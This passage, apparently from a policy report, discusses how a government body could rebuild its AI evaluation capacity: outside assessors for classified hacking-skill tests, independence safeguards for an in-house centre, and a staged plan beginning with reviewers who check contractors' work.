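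Some of the government's testing is now secret for national security reasons. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order gives too much authority to the director of the National Security Agency, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu suggests bringing in research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

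This proposal is practical because these centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. But the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, pays for much of the centres' work, so they would be less able to criticise the agencies independently than an assessor with a different sponsor.

In-house staff therefore solve only some of the problems in the table. CAISSI can judge a contractor's report and start a test quickly, but it cannot make anyone act on its findings. It is also easier to silence than a network, because one superior can instruct the whole centre, while four evaluators with separate funders would each need persuading. A government that wants both speed and independence should give the centre's director a fixed term, publish a date for each unclassified report and record every change requested by officials outside the centre.

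### What to rebuild first

A body that has lost its experts cannot replace them all at once, so it should first hire people who can specify and check work. Without such people, it cannot write a good contract, choose a contractor or interview a specialist properly. Even three or four of them can improve everything the body buys, so they are more valuable than the same number of routine testers.

The next capacity to rebuild is urgent response, because it is the hardest to buy at short notice. The reviewers can form the core of the team, since they already know how tests work and where reports tend to go wrong. The body then needs an investigator who can preserve evidence, a lawyer who knows the access agreements, and outside specialists with clearances and agreed rates.

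The body can bring routine testing back in-house last, because contractors can do it while the body rebuilds. Whether it should do so at all depends on the break-even costs worked out earlier.

| Stage | First steps | Ready for the next stage when |
|---|---|---|
| Specify and check | Hire three or four experienced testers, who rerun a sample of contractors' work | Reviewers catch at least eight of ten planted errors |
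| Respond urgently | Sign agreements with companies and specialists, and hold surprise drills | A qualified team can start work within two days |
| Test routinely | Run the most sensitive or frequent tests alongside the contractor | In-house results agree with the contractor's, or staff can explain the difference |

The numbers are again only suggestions. With ten planted errors, a team that catches 60 per cent of errors in the long run would still catch eight or more by luck about one time in six, so the body should repeat the exercise before relying on the result.

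The order has exceptions. Tests too secret for contractors cannot wait until the last stage. If an incident is already under way, the body should borrow investigators immediately and hire its reviewers afterwards.

Politicians may object that this order gives them little to announce in the first year, since rejecting a contract attracts less attention than opening a new testing laboratory. The body can partly meet this objection by publishing the errors its reviewers find, with sensitive details removed. It should also change its contracts straight away so that suppliers must hand over their test code, logs and instructions. Otherwise the new staff may have to rebuild tests the body has already paid for.
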